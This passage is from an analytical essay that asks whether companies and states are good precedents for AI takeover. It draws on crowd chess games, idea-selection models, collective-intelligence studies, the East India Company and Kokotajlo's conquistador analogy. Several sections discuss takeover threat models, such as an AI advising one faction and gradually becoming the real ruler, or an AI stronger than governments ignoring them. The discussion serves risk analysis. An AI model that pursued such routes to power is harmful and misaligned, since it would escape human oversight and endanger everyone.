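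Grace calls agents like this "pseudo-agents", meaning systems that push towards a goal but don't take every worthwhile opportunity to reach it, which a perfect maximiser would do. People are pseudo-agents too, and so is any physical machine, because perfect maximising would take more computation than anything could perform. The strong form of the fear about AI draws on the idea of a perfect maximiser, which would have a reason to control anything that might help it. A company that overlooks opportunities, or passes them up because a director is afraid of prison, has much less reason to seek that control.

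### How far company goals differ from ours

Premise 3 is that the goals of companies differ from humanity's, and in one sense they clearly do. Arbital accepts that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have acted psychopathically towards the outside world. But even a tobacco firm consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. The page allows that a board might somehow end up pressing a button that turned everyone, including the directors, into paperclips. But it denies that most companies, under most circumstances, act in a unified way against the personal interests of all their owners and staff.

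The strategic voting that complicated group agency is a safeguard here. A director who would misreport her opinion to stop an unprofitable launch would certainly do so to stop a fatal one, and employees might refuse to carry it out. The safeguard is weaker against harm that comes late or that everyone shares. A company's emissions can eventually hurt all its owners and staff, even though each of them gains this year from continuing. So a company can seriously harm its own members, but as a side effect, without anyone seeking control over humanity's future.

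The goals that people fear in AI are much further from human values than companies' goals are. Grace describes human values as a region, because people would probably still disagree after long reflection. She places a larger region around it, where incentives can control an agent's behaviour reliably enough. Particularly evil people, for example, mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. Companies seem to belong in this larger region, since they usually earn money by selling things people want, and fines and lawsuits can make harmful behaviour unprofitable. Grace suspects the larger region shrinks as agents become more capable. But she thinks an AI trained on enough human examples might end up close to human values anyway, much as AI systems have learned what faces look like.

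She also doubts that most goals make conquest worthwhile. One of her own goals is a good romance, and she grants that ruling the universe might help with it if it took no effort or resources. Since it would take enormous amounts of both, she finds the idea laughable, and she thinks the same is true of almost any human goal. She then imagines superintelligent AI systems trying to maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. In this scenario, people buy astonishing amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but murdering everyone is never the best strategy.

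The point applies to companies at least as well. A soft-drinks company that ruled the world could ban its competitors, but any serious attempt to take over would cost far more than the extra sales were worth. Grace also argues that an agent needs to care a lot about the distant future before gathering power becomes a sensible first step. Someone who wants above all to win their current timed chess game will not stop to build a fortune and invest it in improving their chess. A company may last for centuries, but the people who run it mostly plan only years ahead.

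Premise 1 therefore holds fairly well for large companies in their routine business, and less well when their leaders are divided. Premise 3 holds only in a mild sense. Companies' goals differ from the public interest enough to cause real harm, but not enough to make us expect a takeover, partly because taking over the world would be so hard. Grace accepts that it would probably be easier for an AI than for her, and says that how much easier is an empirical question. If it became easy enough, an agent with quite ordinary commercial goals might find it worth attempting, and the restraint of companies that never had such an easy opportunity would be poor evidence that the agent would hold back.

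### States

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. They are also plausible agents, at least abroad, where a government can sign a treaty or declare war on behalf of the whole country. At home they are less clearly agents, because ministries, courts and parties often work against one another. A personal dictatorship may act with great unity, but only because it carries out one person's wishes. It then resembles Kuipers's tiny company, whose agency is really that of its founder. If such a state fails to conquer the world, we learn more about an ambitious human with enormous resources than about an artificial agent with goals of its own.

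Premise 3 is stronger for states than for companies. A company's goals stay near ours largely because its owners, staff and customers can object or leave. Most people do not choose their state, many cannot easily leave it, and the foreigners it attacks have no say in its decisions. The argument from cost is also weaker for states. Companies that want territory usually want it for profit, whereas governments have often sought power over their neighbours for security or glory. For some governments, conquest has been the goal itself, so Grace's comparison with romance does not fit them.

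Even so, the rulers of expanding states have generally wanted subjects who would pay taxes, serve in armies and obey. They have killed enormous numbers of people in pursuit of that, but unlike the paperclip maximiser, they had no use for a world without people.

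## Which tasks an organisation does better than its best member

Premise 2 of the corporation argument, that companies and states are superhuman, is clearly true for some kinds of work. Boeing designs better airliners than any one of its engineers could. But in chess, thousands of people voting on each move have struggled to hold a draw against one champion. Whether a group can outdo its best member depends mostly on how well the work splits into parts and how easily the members can tell good contributions from bad ones.

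### Work that splits into parts

An airliner needs engines, wings, a frame and electronics, and each of these is a profession in itself. A company can give every part to people who have spent their careers on it, and they can all work at the same time. Robert Miles, who makes the same point about rockets, thinks specialisation makes an organisation superhumanly broad but not superhumanly clever, because each part is still only as good as a human specialist can make it. He is right about the parts, but the finished product can be far better than anything one person could produce. A lone engineer would take longer to design an airliner and would also design some parts badly, because nobody lives long enough to master all the trades involved.

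This kind of cooperation depends on the parts connecting in simple ways. The people who design a wing need to know what the engine weighs and how hard it pushes, but they can ignore how its turbine blades are cooled. When everyone needs to know nearly everything the others are doing, adding people helps less because more time goes into explaining things to one another.

Groups can also gain by having many people vote on the same question. According to the research reviewed in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote works if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes,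 the vote is no better than asking one of them.

The gains can run out quickly. *Crowd IQ* (2024) pooled people's answers to an IQ test and scored the result as if one person had given it. The score rose as the crowd grew, but levelled off at about 115 once it had 14 members. That is one standard deviation above the population average, and about one person in six scores that high alone. The crowd could beat its smartest member when its members had similar ability, but the smartest member did better when their abilities varied. Large companies employ people of varied ability, so for questions like those on an IQ test they would usually do better to find their cleverest employee than to hold a vote.

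### Kasparov against the World

Chess is harder to divide up than aircraft design. People can study different moves separately, but somebody has to keep the whole plan in mind to choose a move that fits it. The best-known test of a crowd at chess was in 1999, when the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves.

Microsoft hosted the game, which began on 21 June. Kasparov moved every other day. Four coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a reply, and the public had until the next morning to vote. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that an estimated three million people visited the site and that the number voting soon grew to about 5,000. Between 90 and 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people came to do most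 of the respected unofficial analysis.

For a long time the World played very well. On the tenth move it surprised Kasparov with a queen move that nobody had played in that position in any recorded game. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old coach who proposed it, says in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) that she found it while looking at positions on a pocket set. She checked it with her trainers, explained it to another coach, and won the vote. Kasparov called it "an important contribution to chess". Krush then collected the bulletin board's ideas in a growing file of analysis, and strong grandmasters sent her theirs. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, though one vote was as close as 42.61% to 42.14%.

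The World's trouble began in the endgame. On move 51 the bulletin board's preferred move narrowly lost the vote, and some people claimed to have rigged it. Microsoft said this was impossible, but a member of the team then showed that he could supply 5% of the votes for a move by himself. The position was still a draw at move 54. Krush and most of the bulletin board wanted to push a pawn. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that later computer analysis showed would have held the draw. The voters pushed the pawn, which lost by force, though the win was so long that Kasparov missed it in his analysis just after the game.

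On move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's advice, and voters chose a weaker move. Frustrated players then voted to give away the queen, but Microsoft threw out that vote because of ballot stuffing. The World resigned on 22 October, after 62 moves.

Both sides in Kasparov's game against the World had help, so it was not a clean experiment. Kasparov had two helpers, and afterwards admitted that he had been reading the World's bulletin board. The World had chess computers, which by then were useful for much of the game. Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. A schoolgirl and thousands of strangers had pushed the champion very hard, so the group did much better than its typical member. It is less clear that it did better than its best member, because the grandmasters who helped included Alexander Khalifman, who took time off during the game to win one of the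 two rival world championships.

A crowd did better against a later champion in 2025, when more than 143,000 people signed up to play Magnus Carlsen, with five coaches and 24 hours for each move. The game ended in a draw after 32 moves (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The crowd nearly lost the game on move five, when 35% of the voters chose a move that would have given away a piece. That move came second by only 700 votes. Morse (2025), in *Magnus Carlsen held to draw by 143,000 opponents*, counts 508,000 votes over the whole game, about 16,000 a move, or roughly one in nine of those who had signed up.

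The year before 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000, as Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. Carlsen beat a team of Norwegians in 2014 and drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was eleven. The size of the crowd seems to have mattered little. If 143,000 people could combine their skill as aircraft engineers do, they should have beaten Carlsen easily.

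Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about Go on Arbital. In 2010, a company as large as Microsoft could have searched its staff for the strongest Go player, but it would not have played much better than that person and would have lost to the world champion. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so a company is usually a worse strategist than its smartest employee, and often worse than its chief executive.

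Miles gives no measurements for this, and much strategic work can be divided. Staff can study rivals, estimate costs and look for flaws in a plan at the same time, and even Kasparov wanted assistants. But a company cannot easily improve the final choice by spreading it over a thousand people. Miles thinks that when a company outsmarts its competitors, it is usually because a few of its decision-makers are unusually clever.

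### Picking the best of a thousand ideas

A company that cannot split one act of thinking among a thousand people can instead ask each of them for a complete idea and use the best. Miles built a simple model of this. It is worth reworking because the results depend heavily on two things he mentioned but left out of the calculation.

Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Most ideas are then worth between 80 and 120, and a few are brilliant or terrible. If *n* people each have an idea, and the company always picks the best, the expected quality of its choice is

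100 + 20 × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The company can therefore expect an idea worth about 111 from two people, 150 from a hundred and 165 from a thousand. (The figures Miles gives in his video are lower, and fit a standard deviation nearer 10.) Asking all eight billion people on earth would raise the result only to about 228.

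But people's ideas are not independent. Colleagues have read the same books and know the same facts, so when one has a poor idea about a hard problem, the others probably do too. Suppose the quality of any two people's ideas has a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance is then common to everyone, so the company can select only on the other half, which has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.5, or about 14.1. The best of a thousand ideas is now worth about 146.

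The company also has to identify the best idea. Suppose its judges' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' true quality. The top-rated idea will often be a decent one that the judges overrated, and its expected advantage over the average idea will be only half that of the best one. The expected result for a thousand people falls to 100 + 0.5 × 14.1 × 3.24, or about 123.

| People asked | Independent ideas, perfect judges | Ideas correlated at 0.5, perfect judges | Ideas correlated at 0.5, judges' ratings correlated at 0.5 with quality |
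|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 111 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 123 |

In the last column, going from a hundred people to a thousand adds only five points. Keeping the hundred but finding judges whose ratings correlate at 0.75 with quality would add nine. A single person whose ideas averaged 130 would do better than the thousand.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out how members of real groups improve one another's ideas. Krush's file of analysis, for example, let each player start from what the others had already found. The model therefore underestimates groups that work well together. It still explains why a large company can follow a mediocre idea when its employees have plenty of good ones.

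### Ideas that nobody recognises

Bad judges not only make good ideas harder to adopt but block some of them entirely. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that a professional commentator took it for a mistake, but the move was a large part of why the program won.

AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in ten thousand. A company that collected ten thousand independent suggestions would therefore have had about a 63% chance of hearing it at least once. The harder part would have been recognising its merit, because the company's best players would have taken it for a beginner's error and rejected it. Similarly, Kasparov's opponents had Bacrot's drawing move on their list and voted for a different one.

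A group's choices are limited by what its judges can recognise, however many people it employs. Miles finds it hard to give an example of an idea so good that no human could recognise it as good, since anyone who could give one would have recognised it. Go provides an example because a machine found such a move and the game then showed that it worked.

This limit is looser where a company can test ideas. A website can show two designs to different customers and keep the one that sells more, even if every manager preferred the other. A drug company can run a trial of a compound without knowing why it should work. Because these firms can judge ideas by their results, they can adopt ones that their own experts would have rejected. But testing is sometimes expensive. Almost anyone can tell that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes, while recognising this from the blueprints takes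 nearly the same skill as designing a good one.

A plan to take over the world is very hard to test, because nobody can rehearse it in full and a failed attempt would warn everyone else. The leaders of a company or state would have to recognise a good plan before trying it, so their judgement limits how clever the plan can be. An AI system would also have to choose its plan without a full test, so having more ideas would not be enough to give it an advantage over them here unless its judgement were also better than theirs.

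### What small groups do in experiments

If recognition matters this much, groups should do best on problems where a correct answer is easy to prove. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who spent decades comparing groups with individuals, studied such a problem. Ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and gets the answer in letters too. The solver then guesses what one letter stands for and learns whether the guess is right. The aim is to break the whole code in as few turns as possible.

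Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, compared groups with equal numbers of students working alone. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of individuals, while pairs matched the better of two. So a group can do better than its best member, even on a task that looks like one line of reasoning.

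This task suits groups because members can check each other's suggestions. Simple arithmetic can show that a bad suggestion conflicts with an earlier answer, and a member who thinks of a clever sum can explain what it would reveal. Few business strategies can be checked this way. The results also give no reason to think the advantage grows with group size, because groups of five did no better than groups of three.

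A better-known experiment tested whether some groups are generally cleverer than others. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call whatever these results have in common "general intelligence". Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, the tasks included puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

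Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the differences between them. This factor is called *c*, for collective intelligence. It was not strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. It tended to be higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's feelings and took more equal turns in conversation, and in groups with more women.

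Other researchers doubted that *c* was separate from the members' own ability. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking equal turns to speak or from having more women. If they are right, a group's ability depends mainly on the ability of its members.

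Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies, covering more than 1,300 groups, in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did, although skill also mattered. Two of them had worked on the 2010 study, so the result is not independent, but it rests on much more data than either earlier paper.

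The dispute over *c* is about why some groups of two to five people do better than others, so it doesn't help much in judging whether groups are superhuman. A group can outperform the others and still do worse than a single expert. The dispute does bear on how far organisations could improve. If members' ability explains nearly all of a group's performance, a company can become cleverer only by hiring cleverer people, and the supply of them will soon run out. If the way members work together also matters, there is more room for improvement, though nobody has shown that this carries over from five people to fifty thousand.

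### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

Yudkowsky thinks anyone who calls a company superintelligent should have to show that it doesn't make mistakes other people can predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines this idea in two parts, both of which describe an agent relative to some observer and within some field.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. If you know that a company always underestimates how long its projects will take, you can improve on its forecasts by adding a few months, so the company is not efficient relative to you. The price of a heavily traded share comes closest to an efficient forecast. Such a share may fall 10% next month, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which shares will.

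An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never think of a better way for it to get what it wants. A good chess program has this property relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks silly to you, you should conclude that you have missed something. An agent that was both epistemically and instrumentally efficient, in every field and relative to all of humanity, would almost certainly be a superintelligence.

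Companies fall well short of instrumental efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or abandons a policy that outsiders had long considered a mistake. Investors could see the mistake but could not make money by correcting it, because the share price already reflected it and they did not run the company. The shares were efficiently priced even though the company was doing something stupid. Yudkowsky notes that economic history is full of such stories and that nobody finds them hard to believe. If a company were instrumentally efficient, a government could get the best nuclear power station imaginable just by writing a good enough contract.

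Some companies could become more efficient forecasters by running internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready by June, and the odds combine what they know. Yudkowsky points out that very few companies do this, and suggests that the results embarrass overconfident managers. He knows of no comparable way to combine many people's sense of strategy.

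A company can still be efficient relative to most of us within its own trade. A passenger who thinks they have found a better shape for Boeing's wing is almost certainly wrong, for the same reason that a beginner who thinks they have found a better move than the chess program is wrong. But other aircraft makers, and some of Boeing's own engineers, may well be right when they think they have found a better shape. Companies have rivals and critics who can see their errors, and a superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense would not.

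One commenter on the page objected that efficiency is the wrong test, because arguments about the danger of AI seldom depend on a system being smarter than people in every way, and nothing special seems to happen when a system reaches that level. The commenter thought it more useful to picture an AI as an idealised corporation than as an idealised human, but considered neither picture very good. Someone replied that efficiency is a compact way to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations.

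The objection is a good one for the early stages of AI. An AI could be very dangerous while still making mistakes that a person could spot, just as armies have conquered their neighbours despite blunders that were obvious at the time. The inefficiency of companies therefore does not stop them from being a fair precedent for AI systems that are also inefficient. But efficiency matters to the people trying to stop an agent. They can defeat a company or a state partly by waiting for it to do something foolish, and by planning against a strategy they understand. They would lose that advantage against an AI that never made a mistake they could foresee, and no company has shown us what it is like to oppose such an agent.

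### How far premise 2 is true

Companies and states are superhuman in how much they can get done and at work that many specialists can share. They can also beat their best member at some problems where a right answer is easy to prove. At work that depends on one person's grasp of the whole, they do about as well as the best person they can find and persuade the others to follow, and often worse. Adding people does little to change this. Premise 2 is only that organisations do many things no individual can do, so it is true as stated.

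A takeover would need both sorts of work. Much of it would split up well, including making weapons, moving supplies, hacking computers, and watching or persuading millions of people. A large organisation could do all of this far better than any individual. Choosing the plan, judging the moment and guessing how others will respond would be harder to divide, as in chess. The organisation would rely on human strategists for these tasks, and its opponents would have strategists about as good.

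The history of companies and states is therefore evidence about agents with superhuman resources and roughly human judgement. An AI company running a million copies of a system no wiser than a good employee might be such an agent, so the precedent is fairly close in that case. It is a poor precedent for a system that could regularly find and recognise the strategic equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37.

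## Companies that ruled territories

Premise 4 of the corporation argument is that no company or state has taken over the world. This is true of companies, but one came closer than the premise suggests. The English East India Company began as a group of merchants looking for spices. It ended up ruling a fifth of the world's population, according to Phillips and Sharman's *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (2020).

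### How a trading company came to rule India

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade in the Indian Ocean region. For the next century and a half it was weak on land. The Mughal emperor had over 100 million subjects and hundreds of thousands of cavalry, while the company rarely had more than a thousand soldiers. It bought land from local rulers, hired guards for its trading posts and traded on whatever terms it could get.

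During the eighteenth century the Mughal Empire broke up into competing states, and from the 1740s the British and French fought each other in India. The East India Company's armies, until then little more than guards, began to grow in that decade, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*.

The turning point came in Bengal, India's richest province. Its ruler, the nawab Siraj-ud-Daulah, was negotiating with the French, and the company wanted to replace him. So did Mahtab Rai, head of the Jagat Seth banking family, who feared that the nawab would seize his wealth. According to the National Army Museum, the bankers and Robert Clive, the company's commander, secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. The bankers were valuable allies, since The Week's *Bankrolling a battle* (2020) reports that the family controlled Bengal's economy.

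The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, of whom 2,100 were sepoys (Indian soldiers with European training), against the nawab's roughly 50,000. The fighting lasted a few hours and killed fewer than thirty of Clive's men. According to UCLA's *Battle of Plassey*, the plotters had settled the outcome beforehand, and most of the nawab's soldiers had taken bribes to surrender early or change sides. Mir Jafar became nawab. The company gained about £2.5 million, and Clive personally received £234,000.

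In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 East India Company troops defeated an army of nearly 40,000. The next year the weakened Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes and customs duties in Bengal, which had around 30 million people. This probably mattered more than the victory at Buxar or the one at Plassey seven years before it, because the company could now pay soldiers out of taxes and use them to conquer more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 250,000, larger than many countries had. It defeated Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs in a series of wars that ended in 1849, and by the mid-1850s it governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

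### Why it won

Most of the soldiers who conquered India for the East India Company were Indian. Its officers were British, but it recruited easily because it offered good pay, pensions and land grants in a society that respected warriors. Allied Indian princes supplied more troops. Its opponents rarely stayed united against it for long, and at Plassey the nawab's general and bankers sided with the company.

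Money also helped the East India Company. In *Rethinking the origins of British India*, Roy (2013) finds that only one way of turning tax revenue into military strength worked in eighteenth-century India. He attributes the company's success partly to the resources it could tax and partly to its rivals' strategies. A ruler who could not pay his soldiers regularly was at a serious disadvantage against a company that had Bengal's revenues.

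The British state also supported the company. The Crown lent it regiments in emergencies, and regular British land and sea forces helped it take power in Bengal. The government had good reason to help, since customs duties on the company's imports at one time made up a tenth of government revenue. *Company-state at home* (Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues, 2025) argues that government bureaucracies did not alone build Britain's capacity to raise revenue, and treats the company as part of that system.

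Conquest usually costs a company more than it is worth, but in 1757 conquering Bengal was cheap and very profitable, and the East India Company did it. This is some evidence that agents with ordinary commercial goals will take control where doing so is easy.

It is unclear how far the East India Company itself drove its conquests in India. Its directors were in London, months away by ship, and the National Army Museum attributes its expansion to a mixture of personal ambition, commercial interest, worries about security and the need for revenue. Robert Clive got rich from his victory at Plassey whether or not the conquest was good for shareholders. The conquest was therefore partly a case of ambitious people using a company's money and soldiers for their own gain. An AI system might have no such employees, but it would still need other people's money and soldiers, and Clive found both in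 India.

### How Parliament took control

The East India Company governed Bengal badly. A famine in 1770 killed millions, and company officials who returned to Britain became notorious for their fortunes. The company kept running short of money. In 1773, when it needed a government loan, Parliament passed an act regulating its management in London and Bengal. An act in 1784 put its political and military decisions under a board of ministers. The politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in disguise of a merchant" and thought the empire too important to leave to traders. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading privileges in 1833.

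In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and local rulers and thousands of ordinary people joined them. The British put down the uprising after a long and brutal war, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

The East India Company gave way to Parliament without fighting, even though it had a quarter of a million soldiers. The soldiers were thousands of miles from London, and their officers were British and mostly expected to go home. The directors and shareholders lived under English law, and the company needed Parliament to renew its charter. An agent can therefore be overwhelmingly strong in one place while people elsewhere can still control it easily, as long as it depends on them.

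### The Dutch company and other company-states

Phillips and Sharman call the East India Company a "company-state", meaning a company that had shareholders and existed to make a profit but could also wage war, collect taxes, mint money and try criminals. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was for a long time more powerful than its English counterpart. By 1650 it had 150 ships and 15,000 men. It took Malacca and Ceylon from the Portuguese and exterminated the inhabitants of the Banda Islands. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands.

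European rulers of the time wanted overseas trade and colonies but could rarely afford the ships and soldiers. Company-states could afford them because their investors pooled money for the long term instead of for a single voyage, so losing one fleet did not end the business. Having their own forces made protection cheaper and allowed them to attack competitors. They also managed distant staff better. The English company let employees hold shares and trade on their own account, which gave them some reason to care whether the company prospered. The Portuguese crown, by contrast, sent officials to Asia for three years at a time, and many spent their terms diverting the king's income to themselves.

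Rulers had to delegate real power to these companies to attract investors. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal set up their own companies but kept control of them, and investors stayed away. French kings broke so many promises to shareholders that nobles could pay off fines by buying shares.

Phillips and Sharman give two main reasons for the decline of company-states. Trading posts made money, but governing large populations and fighting large wars cost more than they brought in. The Dutch East India Company's administrative costs exceeded its trading revenue for most of the eighteenth century. It was bankrupt by 1800, and its territories became Dutch colonies. States also learned to govern territory and protect trade themselves, with salaried officials chosen by examination and navies that could suppress piracy. A late-nineteenth-century revival of company-states failed, and the German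 New Guinea Company, for example, lasted only from 1885 to 1899.

The historian Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* in the London Review of Books, sees a tension between the importance they claim for company-states and their own evidence that many were puny. Six in ten of the men the Royal African Company sent to Africa died in their first year, and the kingdom of Dahomey easily expelled the company from its fort at Whydah in 1727. By the 1860s the Hudson's Bay Company's charter covered a twelfth of the world's land, but only about 13,000 white settlers lived there. The Dutch West India Company captured half of Brazil but lost it in 1653, largely because its powerful Amsterdam shareholders had decided that peace was more profitable than war.

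These cases make the corporation argument look stronger. Most companies with a legal right to make war conquered little or nothing, and some gave up when it became unprofitable. The two large exceptions succeeded where local rulers were weak or divided and European states were too far away to interfere.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some writers about AI have drawn a more alarming lesson from the same period of conquest. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his 2020 essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues against a model of takeover that he considers simplistic and attributes to Grace, among others. In that model, an agent must become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

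His counterexamples are three expeditions from Spain and Portugal. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with even fewer soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports in the Indian Ocean between 1510 and 1515, usually with about a thousand Europeans.

Kokotajlo thinks steel, guns, horses and ships mattered but were not enough to explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and training and gone home. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had practice. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for a century. Their opponents had never met anyone like them and misjudged what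 they would do. Kokotajlo concludes that in favourable circumstances, an AI might need only a similar lead to take over, without any miraculous technology.

The most common objection is that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded, because smallpox and other Old World illnesses killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity. Kokotajlo replies that losing 90% of a population should reduce its strength by about 90%. Defenders who had outnumbered the invaders 10,000 to one would still outnumber them 1,000 to one. But an epidemic can also kill the leaders and break the chain of command. If it destroys 99.9% of a society's ability to fight, the effective ratio falls to ten to one, which invaders with better weapons could well overcome.

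Kokotajlo also points out that disease did not help Afonso, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had the same illnesses as Europeans. That is true, but Afonso took ports rather than an empire, and he failed to capture Aden in 1513. The example in which disease did not help is also the smallest conquest of the three. For a time Kokotajlo added the proviso that his lesson applied to times of chaos, but he dropped it after reading several histories.

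Another objection is that the small forces were not small. By Kokotajlo's own account, 98% of Cortés's army consisted of native allies, many of them from peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. One could fairly describe the conquest as a war among Mexicans that left the Spanish in power. Kokotajlo sees this as part of the lesson, and imagines an AI that advises one group of humans, helps it defeat the others and gradually becomes the real ruler. The East India Company did something like this to Mir Jafar, who won his throne at Plassey but found that the company held the power.

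The East India Company may be better evidence than Kokotajlo's American examples that an agent with modest advantages can take over. At least one military historian thinks that Native American military technology was thousands of years behind Europe's, which would be a large advantage. In India both sides had guns, and the company's edge was mostly in training, pay and political skill. But its conquest took about ninety years and had help from the British state, so it is a precedent for a slow takeover by an agent with modest advantages.

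Surprise also seems to matter. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, but its leaders had seen what those powers had done to China, and they modernised the army and economy quickly enough to stay independent. The Incas had no chance to discuss how Pizarro might deceive them, whereas people have already spent years discussing how an AI might. But Bengal's bankers had dealt with the East India Company for decades and still misjudged it.

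### Whether companies already rule

Colley speculates that a modern company-state might not need an army. A firm such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, might need only technology that lets it control or subvert other people's weapons. But governments worried about Huawei's equipment can refuse to buy it.

The claim that companies have already taken over the world usually rests on their economic size. Common Dreams gives no method for its figure of 69 companies among the hundred largest economies, and the number varies a great deal with the method. Rankings generally start from a company's revenue, which is everything customers pay it in a year. Some compare this with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), others with its government's revenue.

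Revenue and GDP measure different things. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $3. Their revenues add up to $6, but GDP rises by only $3, because it counts the $1 of value that each adds to what they bought. To compare a company with a country's GDP, we should use the company's value added, which is roughly its revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services.

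Walmart had revenue of about $681 billion in the year to January 2025. The goods it sold cost about $512 billion, so its value added was at most $169 billion, and somewhat less after subtracting rent, electricity and other bought-in services. Belgium is a useful comparison because its GDP is close to Walmart's revenue.

| Approximate figures for 2024 | Walmart | Belgium | Walmart as a share of Belgium |
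|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue against government revenue | $681 billion | $330 billion | 206% |
| Company revenue against GDP | $681 billion | $665 billion | 102% |
| Value added against GDP | $169 billion at most | $665 billion | 25% at most |

Walmart is twice the size of Belgium, the same size, or a quarter of its size, depending on the comparison. Many more companies rank near the top when they are compared with government revenue rather than GDP, because governments take in only part of their countries' GDP. Comparing revenues arguably shows how much money each organisation handles, but Walmart passes about three quarters of its revenue on to suppliers, and its operating profit that year was only about $29 billion.

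A company's size doesn't give it the powers of a government. Walmart can't tax or imprison people as Belgium can. Common Dreams makes a better case by describing how companies move factories to countries with weak unions or lax environmental laws, so that governments compete to please them. This gives companies power over policy, but a government willing to lose some investment can still change its laws, an option nobody in Bengal had with the East India Company in 1770.

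Premise 4 is true if it means that no company has ruled the world or come close. It would be false if it meant that companies do not take control of people without their consent, since the English and Dutch companies did this to many millions. The people they conquered did not manage to throw them out either. In India, the rising of 1857 failed, and a year later power passed from the English company to the British Crown, which ruled until 1947.

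European states ended company rule because they were stronger than the companies, or because the companies ran out of money. This record is less reassuring than the corporation argument implies, since it suggests that an organisation can be dangerous to people weaker than itself and still obey a stronger government. If an AI became stronger than every government, the history of chartered companies would give little reason to expect it to stop when governments told it to.

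## Totalitarian states and the limits of their control

States are a harder test than companies for premise 4 of the corporation argument, that no company or state has taken over the world. The British and Dutch governments could take over the territories of their trading companies because the governments were stronger, but no organisation had similar power over the governments.

One critic of Grace argues that we should look at governments as well as companies, and that governments have moved some way toward both of the usual kinds of catastrophe, sudden destruction and a gradual accumulation of power. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them more than once, and some have seized control of millions of people and ruined their lives. Companies have a better record partly because no government would let a company keep nuclear weapons or grow into a rival.

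The critic admits that the record of governments could support either side. No government has ever ruled everybody. Even the British Empire, the largest, held only about a quarter of the world's land and people at its height. A reader replied that governments, unlike firms, answer to their citizens, but only some governments do. Those that came closest to complete control answered to nobody, and they are the best test of how much control a collective agent can gain.

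### What makes a state totalitarian

Most dictators want to stay in power and get rich, and they leave alone anyone who doesn't get in the way. Franco's Spain imprisoned its opponents, but the Catholic Church and private businesses largely ran their own affairs. A totalitarian government tries to control churches and businesses too, along with what people read, believe and teach their children.

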